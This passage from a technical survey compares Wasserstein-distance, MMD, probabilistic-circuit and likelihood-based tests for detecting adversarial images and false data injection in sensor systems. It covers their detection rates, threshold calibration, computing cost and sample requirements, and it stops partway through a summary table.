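Caron and colleagues prove how the detection rate depends on this balance between signal and chance. For a batch of $m$ inputs from a distribution $Q_m$, they study $\sqrt{m}\,W(P, Q_m)$. If this quantity grows without limit as $m$ grows, the detection rate approaches 100%. If it shrinks to zero, the detection rate cannot exceed the false positive rate, so the test is no better than guessing. If it approaches a positive constant, the detection rate approaches a value between the false positive rate and 100%.

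Which case applies can depend on how the attacker scales the attack. Suppose again that manipulated inputs alone are at distance 2. The table gives $\sqrt{m}\,W_1$ for three strategies:

| Manipulated inputs in the batch | $m = 100$ | $m = 10{,}000$ | $m = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of them | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| $\sqrt{m}$ of them | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Larger batches help detection only if the attacker manipulates the same share of inputs as the batch grows. If the attacker needs five successes in total, waiting for more data makes detection harder, because the manipulated inputs become a smaller share of the batch.

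For finite batches, Caron and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the detection rate. The corresponding upper bound on the rate of missed detections falls exponentially with the squared margin between $\sqrt{m}\,W$ and the threshold, and the exponent is about six times as large for order 1 as for order 2. These results assume that distances arising by chance shrink like $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is true for one-dimensional data, but they shrink more slowly for raw images.

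Their experiments say little about whether the Wasserstein distance is the better choice. One used batches of 100-dimensional inputs driven by two hidden Gaussian factors, and shifted the mean of those factors. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a symmetric variant of it and the Wasserstein distance all reached an AUROC of 95% once the shift was large enough. All three were computing with the same fitted means and covariances. For Gaussians on a line, for example, the order-2 distance is

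$$W_2^2 = (\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2,$$

where $\mu_1, \mu_2$ are the means and $\sigma_1, \sigma_2$ the standard deviations.

In the other experiment, with digits and clothing, Caron and colleagues scored single images by how far the classifier's output was from uniform. The score therefore measured the classifier's confidence, without comparing the image with training images or generated samples. They report AUROCs of 85.3% for the Wasserstein distance, 84.5% for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, 84.8% for the entropy of the output and 79.9% for the highest class probability.

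The small gaps may not mean much either. The divergence of an output from the uniform distribution equals $\log 10$ minus its entropy, so the two scores should rank images identically. If Caron and colleagues computed the divergence in that direction, the 0.3-point gap between it and entropy came from something other than the choice of score. The Wasserstein distance's lead over entropy is only slightly larger, at 0.5 points.

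### A sliding window of sensor readings

Li and Martínez's detector uses the Wasserstein distance between two sets of real measurements. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking the state of a machine, predicts each sensor reading and then uses the actual reading to correct its estimate. The residual is the difference between the predicted and actual readings. Before deployment, the defender records $N$ residuals from normal operation as a benchmark. In operation, the detector keeps the latest $T$ residuals, dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives.

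At every step it computes the distance between the window and the benchmark by solving a linear program. If $\lambda_{ij}$ is the mass that moves from benchmark residual $r_i$ to window residual $s_j$, the program is

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \lambda_{ij}\,\|r_i - s_j\|^q \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j \lambda_{ij} = \frac1N, \quad \sum_i \lambda_{ij} = \frac1T,$$

and the distance is the $q$-th root of the minimum. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $T = 100$ there are 100,000 unknowns. For a single sensor, sorting both sets gives the same answer.

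The threshold has to cover two chance errors, since neither the benchmark nor the window matches the true distribution of residuals exactly. By the triangle inequality, the measured distance is at most the benchmark's distance from the true distribution plus the window's. Li and Martínez bound each with a concentration inequality, which limits how often a sample strays far from its source, and they add the two bounds:

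$$\alpha = \epsilon_B + \epsilon_D.$$

The benchmark exceeds $\epsilon_B$ with probability at most $\beta$, and the window exceeds $\epsilon_D$ with probability at most $(\Delta - \beta)/(1 - \beta)$. Multiplying the probabilities that each stays within its bound gives at least $1 - \Delta$, so the false positive rate is at most $\Delta$. The guarantee requires independent residuals and noise without heavy tails, but it doesn't require a Gaussian assumption.

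In their simulation, with one sensor and order 1, the bound for $n$ residuals and failure probability $\beta$ is $\sqrt{\log(c_1/\beta)/(c_2 n)}$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the noise. With $\beta = 1\%$ and $\Delta = 5\%$, the threshold is 0.158, the sum of 0.039 from the benchmark and 0.119 from the window. A longer window would lower the threshold but react more slowly, because old residuals dilute the new ones. If falsified residuals are at distance 1 from normal ones, about 16 of the 100 residuals in the window must be falsified before the distance passes the threshold.

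The simulated detector raised false alarms in 3.68% of 10,000 steps of normal operation, within the permitted 5%. Consecutive windows share 99 of their 100 residuals, so the run contains only 100 non-overlapping windows, and the estimate is less precise than one from 10,000 independent windows. Li and Martínez did not report a detection rate, and they omitted the chi-squared detector for lack of space.

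The comparison with the chi-squared detector, which scores a residual by its Gaussian likelihood, is therefore theoretical. The two detectors differ when an attacker makes every reading match the filter's prediction exactly. All residuals are then zero, which gives the lowest possible chi-squared score, so the chi-squared detector never raises an alarm. The Wasserstein distance from a window of zeros to the benchmark is the average size of a normal residual. With the noise used in the simulation, this distance is above 0.2, which is over the threshold.

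Much of that advantage comes from the window. A chi-squared detector that added up its scores over 100 steps, and also flagged unusually low totals, would catch the zeros too. It would still miss residuals that alternate between −1 and 1 when the normal ones are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, because the average square is 1 in both cases.

Neither detector is much use against an attacker who knows the noise distribution and draws false residuals from it. In the simulated setting, such an attack has at least a 96% chance of escaping the Wasserstein detector at any given step. The filter then corrects its estimate with false data and no longer tracks the machine's state. Li and Martínez compute a region that should contain that state with high probability under such an attack, so an operator can judge how much damage to expect.

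### Wasserstein balls around the data

The Wasserstein distance can also help to design a detector that uses a different score. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Feng, Lan and Shang, 2025) starts from the usual design, a likelihood-ratio test that is optimal if disturbances to the machine are Gaussian. When the real disturbances have heavier tails, such a detector can raise so many false alarms that its operators stop trusting it.

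Feng and colleagues instead consider every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the recorded disturbances, a set called a Wasserstein ball. Their approach, distributionally robust detection, requires the false positive rate to stay below its limit for every distribution in the ball. For example, a ball of radius 0.01 includes distributions in which 10% of the disturbances are larger by 0.1, and the rate must stay below its limit even if these larger disturbances push the residual towards the threshold.

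The score is the squared length of a transformed residual, so the detector doesn't have to solve a transport problem while the machine runs. The transformation must meet the false-alarm limit and is chosen to minimise how far an undetected attack can push the machine. These two goals conflict because a detector that tolerates more kinds of noise also gives an attacker more room to avoid detection.

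Das and Ganguly (2026), in *OT-DETECT*, put a ball around each hypothesis, one around residuals from normal operation and one around residuals recorded under attack. A linear program finds the hardest case, which is the pair of distributions, one from each ball, that overlap the most.

For example, suppose all the normal residuals are 0, all the attacked ones are 1, and each ball has radius 0.1. In the pair of distributions that is hardest to tell apart, the normal one has 90% of its mass at 0 and 10% at 1, and the attacked one has 10% at 0 and 90% at 1. A residual of 1 is then nine times as likely under attack, so its log-likelihood ratio is 2.2. Without the balls, the ratio would be infinite, and a single residual of 1 would be enough to declare an attack.

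New residuals seldom coincide with recorded ones. Das and Ganguly therefore place a Gaussian bump on each recorded residual, which turns the two hardest distributions into densities $f_1$ (normal) and $f_2$ (attacked), much as a kernel density estimate does. They accumulate the log-ratio over time with the CUSUM rule, a standard method for detecting a change in a stream:

$$S_t = \max\Big(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log\frac{f_2(z_t)}{f_1(z_t)}\Big),$$

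where $z_t$ is the latest residual. The alarm sounds when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. In the example with $h = 10$, that takes five residuals of 1 in a row, and a residual of 0 cancels one of them.

The method uses the Wasserstein distance to describe what the defender doesn't know about the two distributions, and a likelihood ratio to make the decision. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, that ratio is the right score if the densities are correct.

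Das and Ganguly tested it on a simulated system of four connected water tanks, with 150 normal and 100 attacked residuals for training. The attack began at step 250. The table orders four attacks by the order-1 distance between their residuals and the normal ones. Delays are averages in time steps, and false alarms are the share of runs with an alarm before the attack:

| Distance from normal residuals | Delay, $h = 10$ | False alarms, $h = 10$ | Delay, $h = 50$ | False alarms, $h = 50$ |
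|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 46.4 | 6% | 279.2 | 0% |
| 0.63 | 19.7 | 8% | 87.2 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 2.3 | 10% | 7.9 | 0% |
| 1.80 | 1.2 | 13% | 3.2 | 0% |

Attacks farther from normal operation are much quicker to detect. A CUSUM detector designed for Gaussian noise did about as well against weak Gaussian attacks, but reacted more slowly to strong or non-Gaussian ones.

The results depended heavily on the width of the bumps, which is 0.5 in the table. With a width of 0.1 and $h = 10$, every run had a false alarm, because the densities followed the training residuals too closely. With a width of 1 and $h = 50$, the average delay against the weakest attack rose from 279 to 750.

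The balls probably contributed little in these tests. Their radii were 0.001 or 0.01, and a radius of 0.001 lets only 1% of the mass move by 0.1. The hardest distributions must therefore have been close to the recorded ones, which makes the detector nearly an ordinary likelihood-ratio test. The method also trains on attacked residuals, which in the simulations came from the same kind of attack used to test it, although Das and Ganguly call it independent of the adversary's strategy.

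### Kernel two-sample tests

Batch tests for adversarial images began with a different distance. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Like the order-1 Wasserstein distance, MMD is the largest gap between a function's averages under two distributions, but it limits the function's size instead of its slope and builds it from a kernel $k$, which measures how similar two inputs are. The restriction gives a formula that needs no optimisation:

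$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y),$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from one distribution and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the other.

A permutation test can set the threshold. The detector mixes the batch with the reference inputs, splits the mixture at random many times and computes the discrepancy between the two parts of each split. For a 5% false positive rate, the threshold is the value that only 5% of these discrepancies exceed.

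Grosse and colleagues counted an attack as confidently detected if the test rejected all 200 randomly chosen batches. On MNIST, batches of 50 images were enough for the one-step attack, and batches of 10 were enough for an attack on a linear classifier. An attack that changes about 20 pixels needed batches of 100. Even with batches of 500, the test could not confidently detect an attack that changes a single pixel on average.

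Harmless changes also raised the statistic. MMD was 0.11 between ordinary sets of digits and 0.28 for a weak one-step attack, but 0.31 for mirrored digits and 1.02 for blurred ones. The test also doesn't identify which images in a batch are adversarial, so Grosse and colleagues trained a classifier with an extra class for them.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) repeated the experiment with their own, subtler attack. On CIFAR-10, MMD failed to detect this attack even with all 10,000 test images in the batch. They concluded that statistical tests would not work without significant modification.

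### A batch test built from likelihoods

Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extract more information from a likelihood model by examining its internal computations. A probabilistic circuit is a generative model that combines simple distributions by sums and products. Each node gives the probability of some of the input's variables, and the last node, the root, gives the likelihood of the whole input.

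The test averages the likelihood over the batch at each of many nodes. It then measures the Euclidean distance between these averages and the ones the circuit predicts. A batch can have an ordinary average at the root but unusual averages at other nodes. The predicted averages and a threshold follow from the circuit, so the test needs no reference samples.

The experiments treated one class of a dataset as ordinary and the others as outliers, with no adversarial inputs. These are averages over five tabular datasets at a nominal false positive rate of 5%:

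| Batch size | | All nodes used | MMD | Root likelihood | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Detection rate | 71.6% | 68.1% | 27.6% | 35.2% |
| | False positive rate | 6.5% | 7.1% | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| 100 | Detection rate | 98.7% | 97.9% | 54.2% | 60.8% |
| | False positive rate | 8.6% | 16.6% | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | Detection rate | 100% | 100% | 77.4% | 85.1% |
| | False positive rate | 17.8% | 80.7% | 44.6% | 75.3% |

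"All nodes used" here means the leaves and sums but not the products, which lowered detection when added. The test detects adversarial inputs much better than root likelihood does, which suggests that reducing a batch to a single average likelihood loses much of the evidence.

False positive rates rose with batch size for every method, because they all compared real data with the model. MMD, for instance, used reference samples drawn from the circuit. A larger batch reveals smaller differences, including the model's own errors. If the model's mean is off by 0.05 standard deviations, 10 inputs are too few to detect the error, but the average of 10,000 inputs varies by only 0.01 standard deviations, so the error becomes detectable. On full-resolution MNIST, the node-based test raised false alarms on 82.3% of ordinary batches of 1,000 images.

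A Wasserstein test against generated samples would have the same problem. Li and Martínez avoid it by using real ordinary inputs as the reference.

### Changes of spread in a classifier's features

Zhou and colleagues return to adversarial images and compare features from a classifier's last hidden layer instead of pixels. They argue that MMD mainly detects shifts in the average, whereas attacks also change how widely the features spread and how strongly noise affects them. *USAD* has a separate statistic for each of these changes.

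The variance discrepancy is the squared difference between the spread of a batch and the spread of a set of ordinary images. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between two of its members. If pairs of ordinary images have an average similarity of 0.6 and pairs in the batch 0.4, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.6, and the statistic is $(0.6 - 0.4)^2 = 0.04$.

To compute the perturbation-based covariance discrepancy, *USAD* adds random noise to each image several times and records how the image's features vary together in a covariance matrix. It then uses an MMD to compare the batch's covariance matrices with those of the reference images. Images close to a decision boundary tend to react more strongly to the noise. *USAD* combines both statistics, taking their correlation into account, and sets the threshold with a permutation test.

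The main test used PGD with changes of up to 4 brightness levels on CIFAR-10, batches made up entirely of attacked images, and a false positive rate of 5%:

| Detector | 10 images | 30 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with one kernel | 29.2% | 65.0% | 83.2% |
| Best MMD with several kernels | 75.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Variance discrepancy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Covariance discrepancy | 48.6% | 95.8% | 100% |
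| *USAD* | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even plain MMD works far better here than Carlini and Wagner's result would suggest, although the attacks differ and MMD now compares features. When the attacker also minimised the statistic, the variance discrepancy's detection rate on 10 images fell from 100% to 18.6%. The detection rate of *USAD* as a whole fell to 81.8%, and recovered to 100% with 30 images. Attackers apparently find it hard to keep both the spread and the reaction to noise ordinary.

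Dilution does more damage. These are the detection rates of *USAD* against a stronger PGD attack, of up to 8 levels, when only some of the batch is manipulated:

| Manipulated share | 50 images | 200 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |

At 2%, the test's detection rate is little better than its false positive rate. Larger batches helped less than they could have because the reference set always had 100 images. With $n$ reference images and $m$ images in the batch, the test's precision depends on $nm/(n+m)$, which rises only from 33 to 91 as the batch grows from 50 to 1,000. A defender with more ordinary images could do better by enlarging the reference set as well.

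Zhou and colleagues did not use a Wasserstein distance as a baseline, although the order-2 distance also responds to a change of spread. Like other batch tests, it would have the drawback of detecting any change in the inputs, malicious or not. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of harmless photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, the two statistics raised false alarms on 7.8% and 9.8% of batches instead of the nominal 5%. When the thresholds were raised so that only 1% of these batches caused an alarm, more than 99% of the fully attacked batches were still detected. A defender who has examples of harmless change can therefore use them to set the threshold.

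## Computing time and the number of samples needed

When the Wasserstein distance is used to score a single input against $N$ reference samples, only one transport plan is possible, so the score is the average distance from the input to the samples. Computing it takes about $Nd$ operations in $d$ dimensions. The Wasserstein distance's reputation for being slow to compute and needing very large samples applies to comparisons between two sets, where an algorithm has to search for the transport plan with the smallest average distance.

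Comparing a CIFAR-10 image with 1,000 samples means subtracting, squaring and adding up about 3 million pairs of pixel values. This takes roughly 9 million operations, or a few milliseconds on an ordinary processor. If the Wasserstein distance uses squared distances between images, an image's score depends on the samples only through their mean and total variance. A defender who stores these two quantities can delete the samples and score each image with about 9,000 operations.

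The sampling error of the average distance is $s/\sqrt N$ in any dimension, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the distances from the input to the samples. If $s$ is 4, 1,000 samples give an error of about 0.13, and 4,000 give half that.

Using the same samples for every input helps, because much of the error is then common to all scores and the threshold can offset it. Fresh samples for each input give each score a different error. An error of 0.13 is larger than the 0.08 by which a perturbation at right angles raised a typical photograph's score in the earlier pixel calculation.

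Generating fresh samples also takes far more computation than comparing them with the input. Suppose one pass through a generator takes a billion operations. A GAN needs 1,000 passes to make 1,000 images, which is about 100,000 times the work of the comparison. A diffusion model with 50 steps needs 50,000 passes. An autoregressive model that produces one value at a time needs 3,072 passes per image, or about 3 million in total. Generating new samples for each input makes sense only if the reference distribution depends on the input.

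### Exact distances between batches

To compare $n$ inputs with $n$ reference samples, a detector first computes the distance between each input and each reference sample, which takes about $n^2d$ operations. It then solves a linear program, which takes time proportional to $n^3\log n$ according to *Optimal Transport for Network Comparison* (2026). *A Network Simplex Framework For Discrete Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) gives a similar worst case for advanced versions of the network simplex method, which starts from a valid transport plan and repeatedly swaps one route for a shorter one. The Python library POT uses a variant of this method, according to *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026).

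For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on each side, computing the cost matrix takes about 3 billion operations and solving the transport problem, at $n^3$, takes about 1 billion. For 10,000 images on each side, the two steps take about 300 billion and 1 trillion. These figures ignore constants and logarithms. Interior-point methods lower the exponent from 3 to 2.5, but Burns and Liang (2025) point out in *Log-Averaged Mirror Prox for Fast, Large-Scale Optimal Transport in Linear Space* that these methods can't make good use of GPUs.

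In one dimension, sorting both sets of samples gives the exact Wasserstein distance in about $n\log n$ operations, where $n$ is the number of samples in each set. For example, sorting 10,000 readings from one sensor takes roughly 130,000 comparisons.

### Sinkhorn iterations

Sinkhorn's algorithm finds an approximate plan by adding the entropy penalty with weight $\lambda$. It starts with a table of values $e^{-c_{ij}/\lambda}$, where $c_{ij}$ is the cost of moving mass from input $i$ to sample $j$. It rescales the rows so that each input sends out the right amount of mass, then the columns so that each sample receives the right amount, and repeats both steps until the totals are nearly correct. Each round takes about $n^2$ operations, as *A Survey on Algorithmic Developments in Optimal Transport Problem with Applications* (2025) notes.

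The penalty also biases the result. Suppose two identical sets each have half their mass at 0 and half at 1, and $\lambda = 1$. The table then has 1 on the diagonal and 0.37 elsewhere. Each row adds up to 1.37 but should add up to 0.5, so the algorithm divides every entry by 2.74. The resulting plan moves 0.13 of the mass from 0 to 1 and the same amount from 1 to 0, which gives an estimated distance of 0.27, although the true distance is zero. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the estimate is below 0.0001.

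The Sinkhorn divergence removes this offset by subtracting half the regularised cost of comparing each set with itself. But with squared distances and a very large $\lambda$, it measures only the difference between the two means, so a detector using it would miss the batch of −1s and 1s from the previous section, which the exact distance detects. However, for any fixed $\lambda$, the sampling error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ in every dimension, although the constant grows quickly as $\lambda$ falls.

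A small $\lambda$ also slows the algorithm down. *Block Coordinate Descent Network Simplex Methods for Optimal Transport* (2025) compared Sinkhorn with an exact method. At $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.01, Sinkhorn was faster but had a relatively large error. At 0.001 the two were about equally fast, and at much smaller values Sinkhorn was far slower.

The theoretical guarantees also grow as the permitted error shrinks. In 2017, *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* proved that Sinkhorn iteration can find a cost within $\tau$ of the optimum in about $n^2/\tau^3$ operations. A later analysis improved this to $n^2/\tau^2$, so halving the permitted error quadruples the time. Burns and Liang use mirror prox, which is guaranteed to take $n^2/\tau$ under cautious settings, so halving the error only doubles the time. In their tests, Sinkhorn was faster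 at $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ and above, and their method was much faster at $10^{-6}$.

Memory can limit the problem size before computing time does. With 262,144 points on each side, a method that stores the whole transport plan needs about 512 GB. Burns and Liang instead recompute the plan's entries as needed, and ran a problem of that size in about 38 MB on one GPU, with a four-hour time limit. *FlashSinkhorn* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) does the same for the Sinkhorn algorithm, up to 32 times faster than earlier memory-saving code. It handles squared distances but not unsquared ones, so it can't compute the usual order-1 Wasserstein distance.

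On an RTX 4090 graphics card, Burns and Liang's code took 1.3 milliseconds for one pass over all pairs of 4,096 points, and 250 milliseconds for 65,536 points. Sinkhorn needs two such passes per round, so 1,000 rounds would take about 3 seconds for 4,096 points and 8 minutes for 65,536. Published detectors mostly use batches of between ten and a thousand inputs, so computing time seldom limits them.

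### How fast the distance converges

The number of samples needed is a more serious obstacle. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) bounds the average Wasserstein distance between a distribution and $n$ random samples from it. For the distance of order 1 and data without heavy tails, this average shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$ in one dimension and $n^{-1/d}$ in $d \ge 3$ dimensions.

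The uniform distribution on a cube shows why the second rate can't be improved in general. If we divide the cube into $n$ equal cells and draw $n$ points uniformly at random, more than a third of the cells stay empty on average. The mass that belongs in those cells has to travel a distance comparable to the width of a cell, which is proportional to $n^{-1/d}$.

| Dimension | Rate | Samples needed to halve the error |
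|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as many |
| 4 | $n^{-1/4}$ | 16 times as many |
| 10 | $n^{-1/10}$ | 1,024 times as many |
| 3,072 | $n^{-1/3072}$ | about $10^{925}$ times as many |

The order-2 distance can converge more slowly than the order-1 distance, even in one dimension. Suppose half the mass is at 0 and half at 1. Among 100 samples, the share at 1 typically differs from one half by about 0.04. The order-1 distance between the samples and the true distribution is then 0.04, but the order-2 distance is $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$.

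Photographs don't fill all 3,072 dimensions. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) proves that how fast the error shrinks depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, defined by counting how many small balls it takes to cover nearly all the data. If halving the balls' diameter multiplies their number by $2^s$, the dimension is $s$, and the error with $n$ samples shrinks at a rate of about $n^{-1/s}$. For CIFAR-10, whose intrinsic dimension is estimated at 11 in the section on likelihood, going from 1,000 to 50,000 images reduces the error by only about 30%.

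The lower bound applies to any set of $n$ points, so a defender can't avoid it by choosing the reference images carefully. If the data are clustered, however, convergence can be faster at first. For data in ten balls of radius 0.01 in a space of diameter 1, Weed and Bach prove the fast rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for up to 25,000 samples. Beyond that, the rate can also depend on the shape of the data inside each ball.

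A detector can work without knowing the true distance if it has a threshold that ordinary batches seldom exceed. Weed and Bach also prove that the distance between samples stays close to its average, so a threshold set on ordinary batches can account for a large offset. But small shifts become hard to detect. In a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation 1, two ordinary batches of 100 are about 77 apart by the order-2 distance. An attack that moves one batch by 2 raises the squared distance by about 4, which is less than the chance variation of about 11.

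### Sliced and max-sliced distances

The sliced Wasserstein distance avoids the slow rate by working in one dimension. It projects both sets onto $L$ random lines, computes the distance on each line by sorting the projections, and averages the results. This takes about $Ln(d + \log n)$ operations, and the sampling error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension.

Projecting data onto random lines weakens the signal. *Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distance and its use for GANs* (Deshpande, Hu and colleagues, 2019) considers two Gaussians that differ by a shift $\beta$ in one direction. Projecting them onto a line in direction $\omega$ shrinks the shift to $\beta$ times the cosine of the angle between $\omega$ and the shift. In high dimensions, random directions are almost always nearly at right angles to the shift, so in 3,072 dimensions a shift of 1 typically shrinks to about 0.018.

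The max-sliced distance instead uses the line on which the two sets differ most, and recovers the whole shift. Finding that line is a hard optimisation problem, which Deshpande and colleagues solve only approximately. The search can also find differences due to chance. With 3,072 pixel values per image and only 200 images in total, any two ordinary batches can be completely separated along some line, so the threshold has to be high.

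Both distances can also be small when distributions differ in ways that no single line reveals. Niles-Weed and Shkrob (2026), in *Nearly sharp comparison results for sliced and max-sliced Wasserstein distances*, construct pairs of distributions in a ball of radius 1 that are at least $\rho$ apart, but whose max-sliced distance is at most a constant times $\rho^{1+d/2}$. In ten dimensions with $\rho = 0.1$, that is a constant times one millionth. The construction combines pancake-shaped pieces that face in many directions, so each line shows the difference in only a few of them.

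Attacks needn't look like that. If the cheapest plan moves every input to its nearest reference point, as it might when an attacker slightly alters the reference images themselves, Niles-Weed and Shkrob prove that the full distance is at most $C\sqrt d\,K$ times the sliced one. Here $C$ is a fixed constant, and $K$ is the largest value over all inputs of

$$\min_j \|x - y_j\| \;\sum_j \frac{1}{\|x - y_j\|}.$$

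For an image at distance 1.74 from its original and about 20 from each of 999 other references, this is $1 + 999 \times 1.74/20 \approx 88$. With $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$, slicing could still shrink the distance by a factor in the thousands.

### The power of sliced tests

*Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (Tran and Schreuder, 2025) proves that a sliced test with $n$ inputs and $L$ lines detects any difference whose order-$p$ sliced distance, raised to the power $p$, exceeds a constant divided by $\sqrt{\min(L, n)}$. No test can improve on the $1/\sqrt n$ rate. But the sliced distance can be much smaller than the original shift. For a shift of 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the order-1 sliced distance is about 0.014, so the guarantee requires $n$ and $L$ each to be roughly 4,800 times the square of the constant.

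In experiments, the test was competitive at detecting a larger spread in two of 60 coordinates and at telling a ball from its surface in five dimensions. It also distinguished images of the digit 6 from a mixture with 15% images of 9. It was worse at detecting a shift of the mean than MMD with any of three kernels, as expected from the geometry. Using more lines improved detection but took longer.

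Hu and Lin (2026), in *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests*, learn the projections from data. They use half of each sample to find projections to one, five or ten dimensions and to train a critic on each, and the other half to test whether the critics' average outputs differ. They compare this with MMD and with an earlier test that uses a single three-dimensional projection. These are the detection rates for 250 inputs per sample, at a nominal false positive rate of 5%:

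| Difference between the samples | Dimensions | Learned projections and critics | Single projection | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 91.0% | 69.2% | 91.2% |
| | 500 | 67.6% | 14.0% | 34.2% |
| Variance | 60 | 99.8% | 100% | 95.8% |
| | 500 | 100% | 50.4% | 6.8% |
| Correlations only | 60 | 100% | 100% | 94.0% |
| | 500 | 100% | 14.2% | 4.8% |

The simulated differences are well suited to projections, such as changes in mean and variance that are almost entirely in the first few coordinates. Neither set of simulations included adversarial inputs. Attacks on images often perturb each image in a different direction, so a few projections of the pixels may not capture them.

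### The cost of evaluating a density

A likelihood score needs no reference samples once someone has trained the model, and its cost depends on the type of model.

An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN can compute an image's likelihood in one pass. All 3,072 of the image's values are already known, so the network can compute every conditional probability in parallel. A flow with coupling layers also needs only one pass.

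Estimating a variational autoencoder's lower bound on the log-likelihood takes one pass through the encoder and one through the decoder. A suitably weighted average over 100 random codes gives a tighter bound but takes 100 decoder passes.

Diffusion models take the most computing time. Computing the lower bound on their likelihood term by term takes one network pass per noise level, often 1,000 in all. The alternative is to follow a differential equation from the image to pure noise, which requires, at each step, the trace of the matrix of derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input. An exact trace takes 3,072 derivative computations per step, or about 300,000 for 100 steps. Strasman notes that such a trace requires so much computation that one direct way of training these models is also impractical.

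Estimating the trace randomly takes much less computation than calculating it exactly. The estimate is found by multiplying the matrix on both sides by a vector of random signs, which takes one derivative computation. For the matrix with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), the result is 4 or 2 with equal probability, which averages to the true trace of 3. The same image can therefore receive different scores on different runs unless the defender fixes the random signs.

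### The data needed to estimate a density

Density estimation also converges slowly in high dimensions. For a smooth density, the typical error of a kernel density estimate shrinks as $n^{-2/(4+d)}$ with the best choice of kernel width. Halving the error takes 128 times as many samples in ten dimensions, and about $10^{463}$ times as many in 3,072 dimensions. Deep models need far fewer samples because their architecture builds in assumptions about images, for example that the same local patterns occur everywhere. The quality of their fit therefore depends on those assumptions.

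Fitting even a single Gaussian takes more data than estimating the average distance. For CIFAR-10, the Gaussian's covariance matrix has 4.7 million separate entries. With 1,000 images, the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 2,073 of the 3,072 directions, so the fitted Gaussian has no density. The order-2 Wasserstein score avoids this problem because it needs only the mean and the total variance, which 1,000 images estimate well. However, it ignores the low-variance directions, where attacks are often easiest to detect.

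### Setting the threshold

The same calibration method works for both scores. The defender scores $m$ ordinary inputs that were not used in training, sorts the scores, and sets the threshold at the score in position $(1-\alpha)(m+1)$, rounded up. With 999 inputs and $\alpha = 5\%$, that is the 950th score. If future ordinary inputs come from the same source, the false positive rate is at most 5% on average over repeated calibrations. In a single calibration, the rate typically differs from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points with 999 inputs and about 2 points with 100.

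Calibrating the threshold on training data is a much worse mistake for likelihood than for the average distance. Suppose a defender fits a Gaussian to 50,000 images drawn from a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian. The squared Mahalanobis distance averages 3,072 on the training images and about 3,270 on new ones, because the estimated covariance overfits the training images. A threshold that flags 5% of the training images would flag about 80% of new ordinary images. For the order-2 Wasserstein score, the difference between training and new images is negligible.

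To set a threshold for batches, a defender can score many ordinary batches of the same size or use a permutation test. Tran and Schreuder's test computes the distance for the actual split and for 199 random splits of the pooled data, and raises an alarm if the actual split's distance exceeds the 190th smallest of the 200 values. This keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% for any sample size. The sliced distance makes the test practical, because the test projects and sorts the pooled data once and then needs only a quick pass per split. Hu and Lin avoid resampling by using a threshold from the normal distribution. Concentration bounds like those of Li and Martínez also need no resampling, but they require assumptions about the noise.

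**Generator error.** A threshold set on generated samples can be wrong for real inputs, because the generator's distribution $Q$ may differ from the real distribution $P$. By the triangle inequality, replacing $P$ with $Q$ changes any input's order-1 Wasserstein score by at most $W_1(P, Q)$.

The likelihood score has no such limit. The flow that Danihelka and colleagues trained as a GAN gave real faces far higher scores than its own samples, so a threshold set on those samples would flag almost every real face. Their flow trained by maximum likelihood instead gave its own samples scores about 250 bits per image higher than real faces, which would make the threshold too lenient.

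Calibrating on real inputs corrects the false positive rate for both scores, but neither calibration nor generating more samples corrects the ranking of the inputs. Drawing more samples doesn't reduce any of the three sources of error that Strasman lists for diffusion models: the noise distribution from which generation starts, the learned gradient of the log-density, and the finite number of steps.

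Larger batches also make smaller generator errors detectable, as they did with the probabilistic circuit in the previous section, so ordinary inputs can trigger false alarms. A permutation test against generated samples doesn't prevent this, because it limits the false alarm rate only if ordinary inputs and generated samples follow the same distribution.

### Both scores side by side

In the table, $N$ is the number of reference samples, $n$ the number of inputs in a batch (and the number of references it is compared with), $d$ the number of values per input, $L$ the number of lines and $s$ the intrinsic dimension, assumed to be above 2. A pass is one evaluation of the network.

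| Score | Input | Access needed | Cost of scoring | Sampling error | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, order 1 | One | Reference samples | $Nd$ | $1/\sqrt N$ | Generator error |
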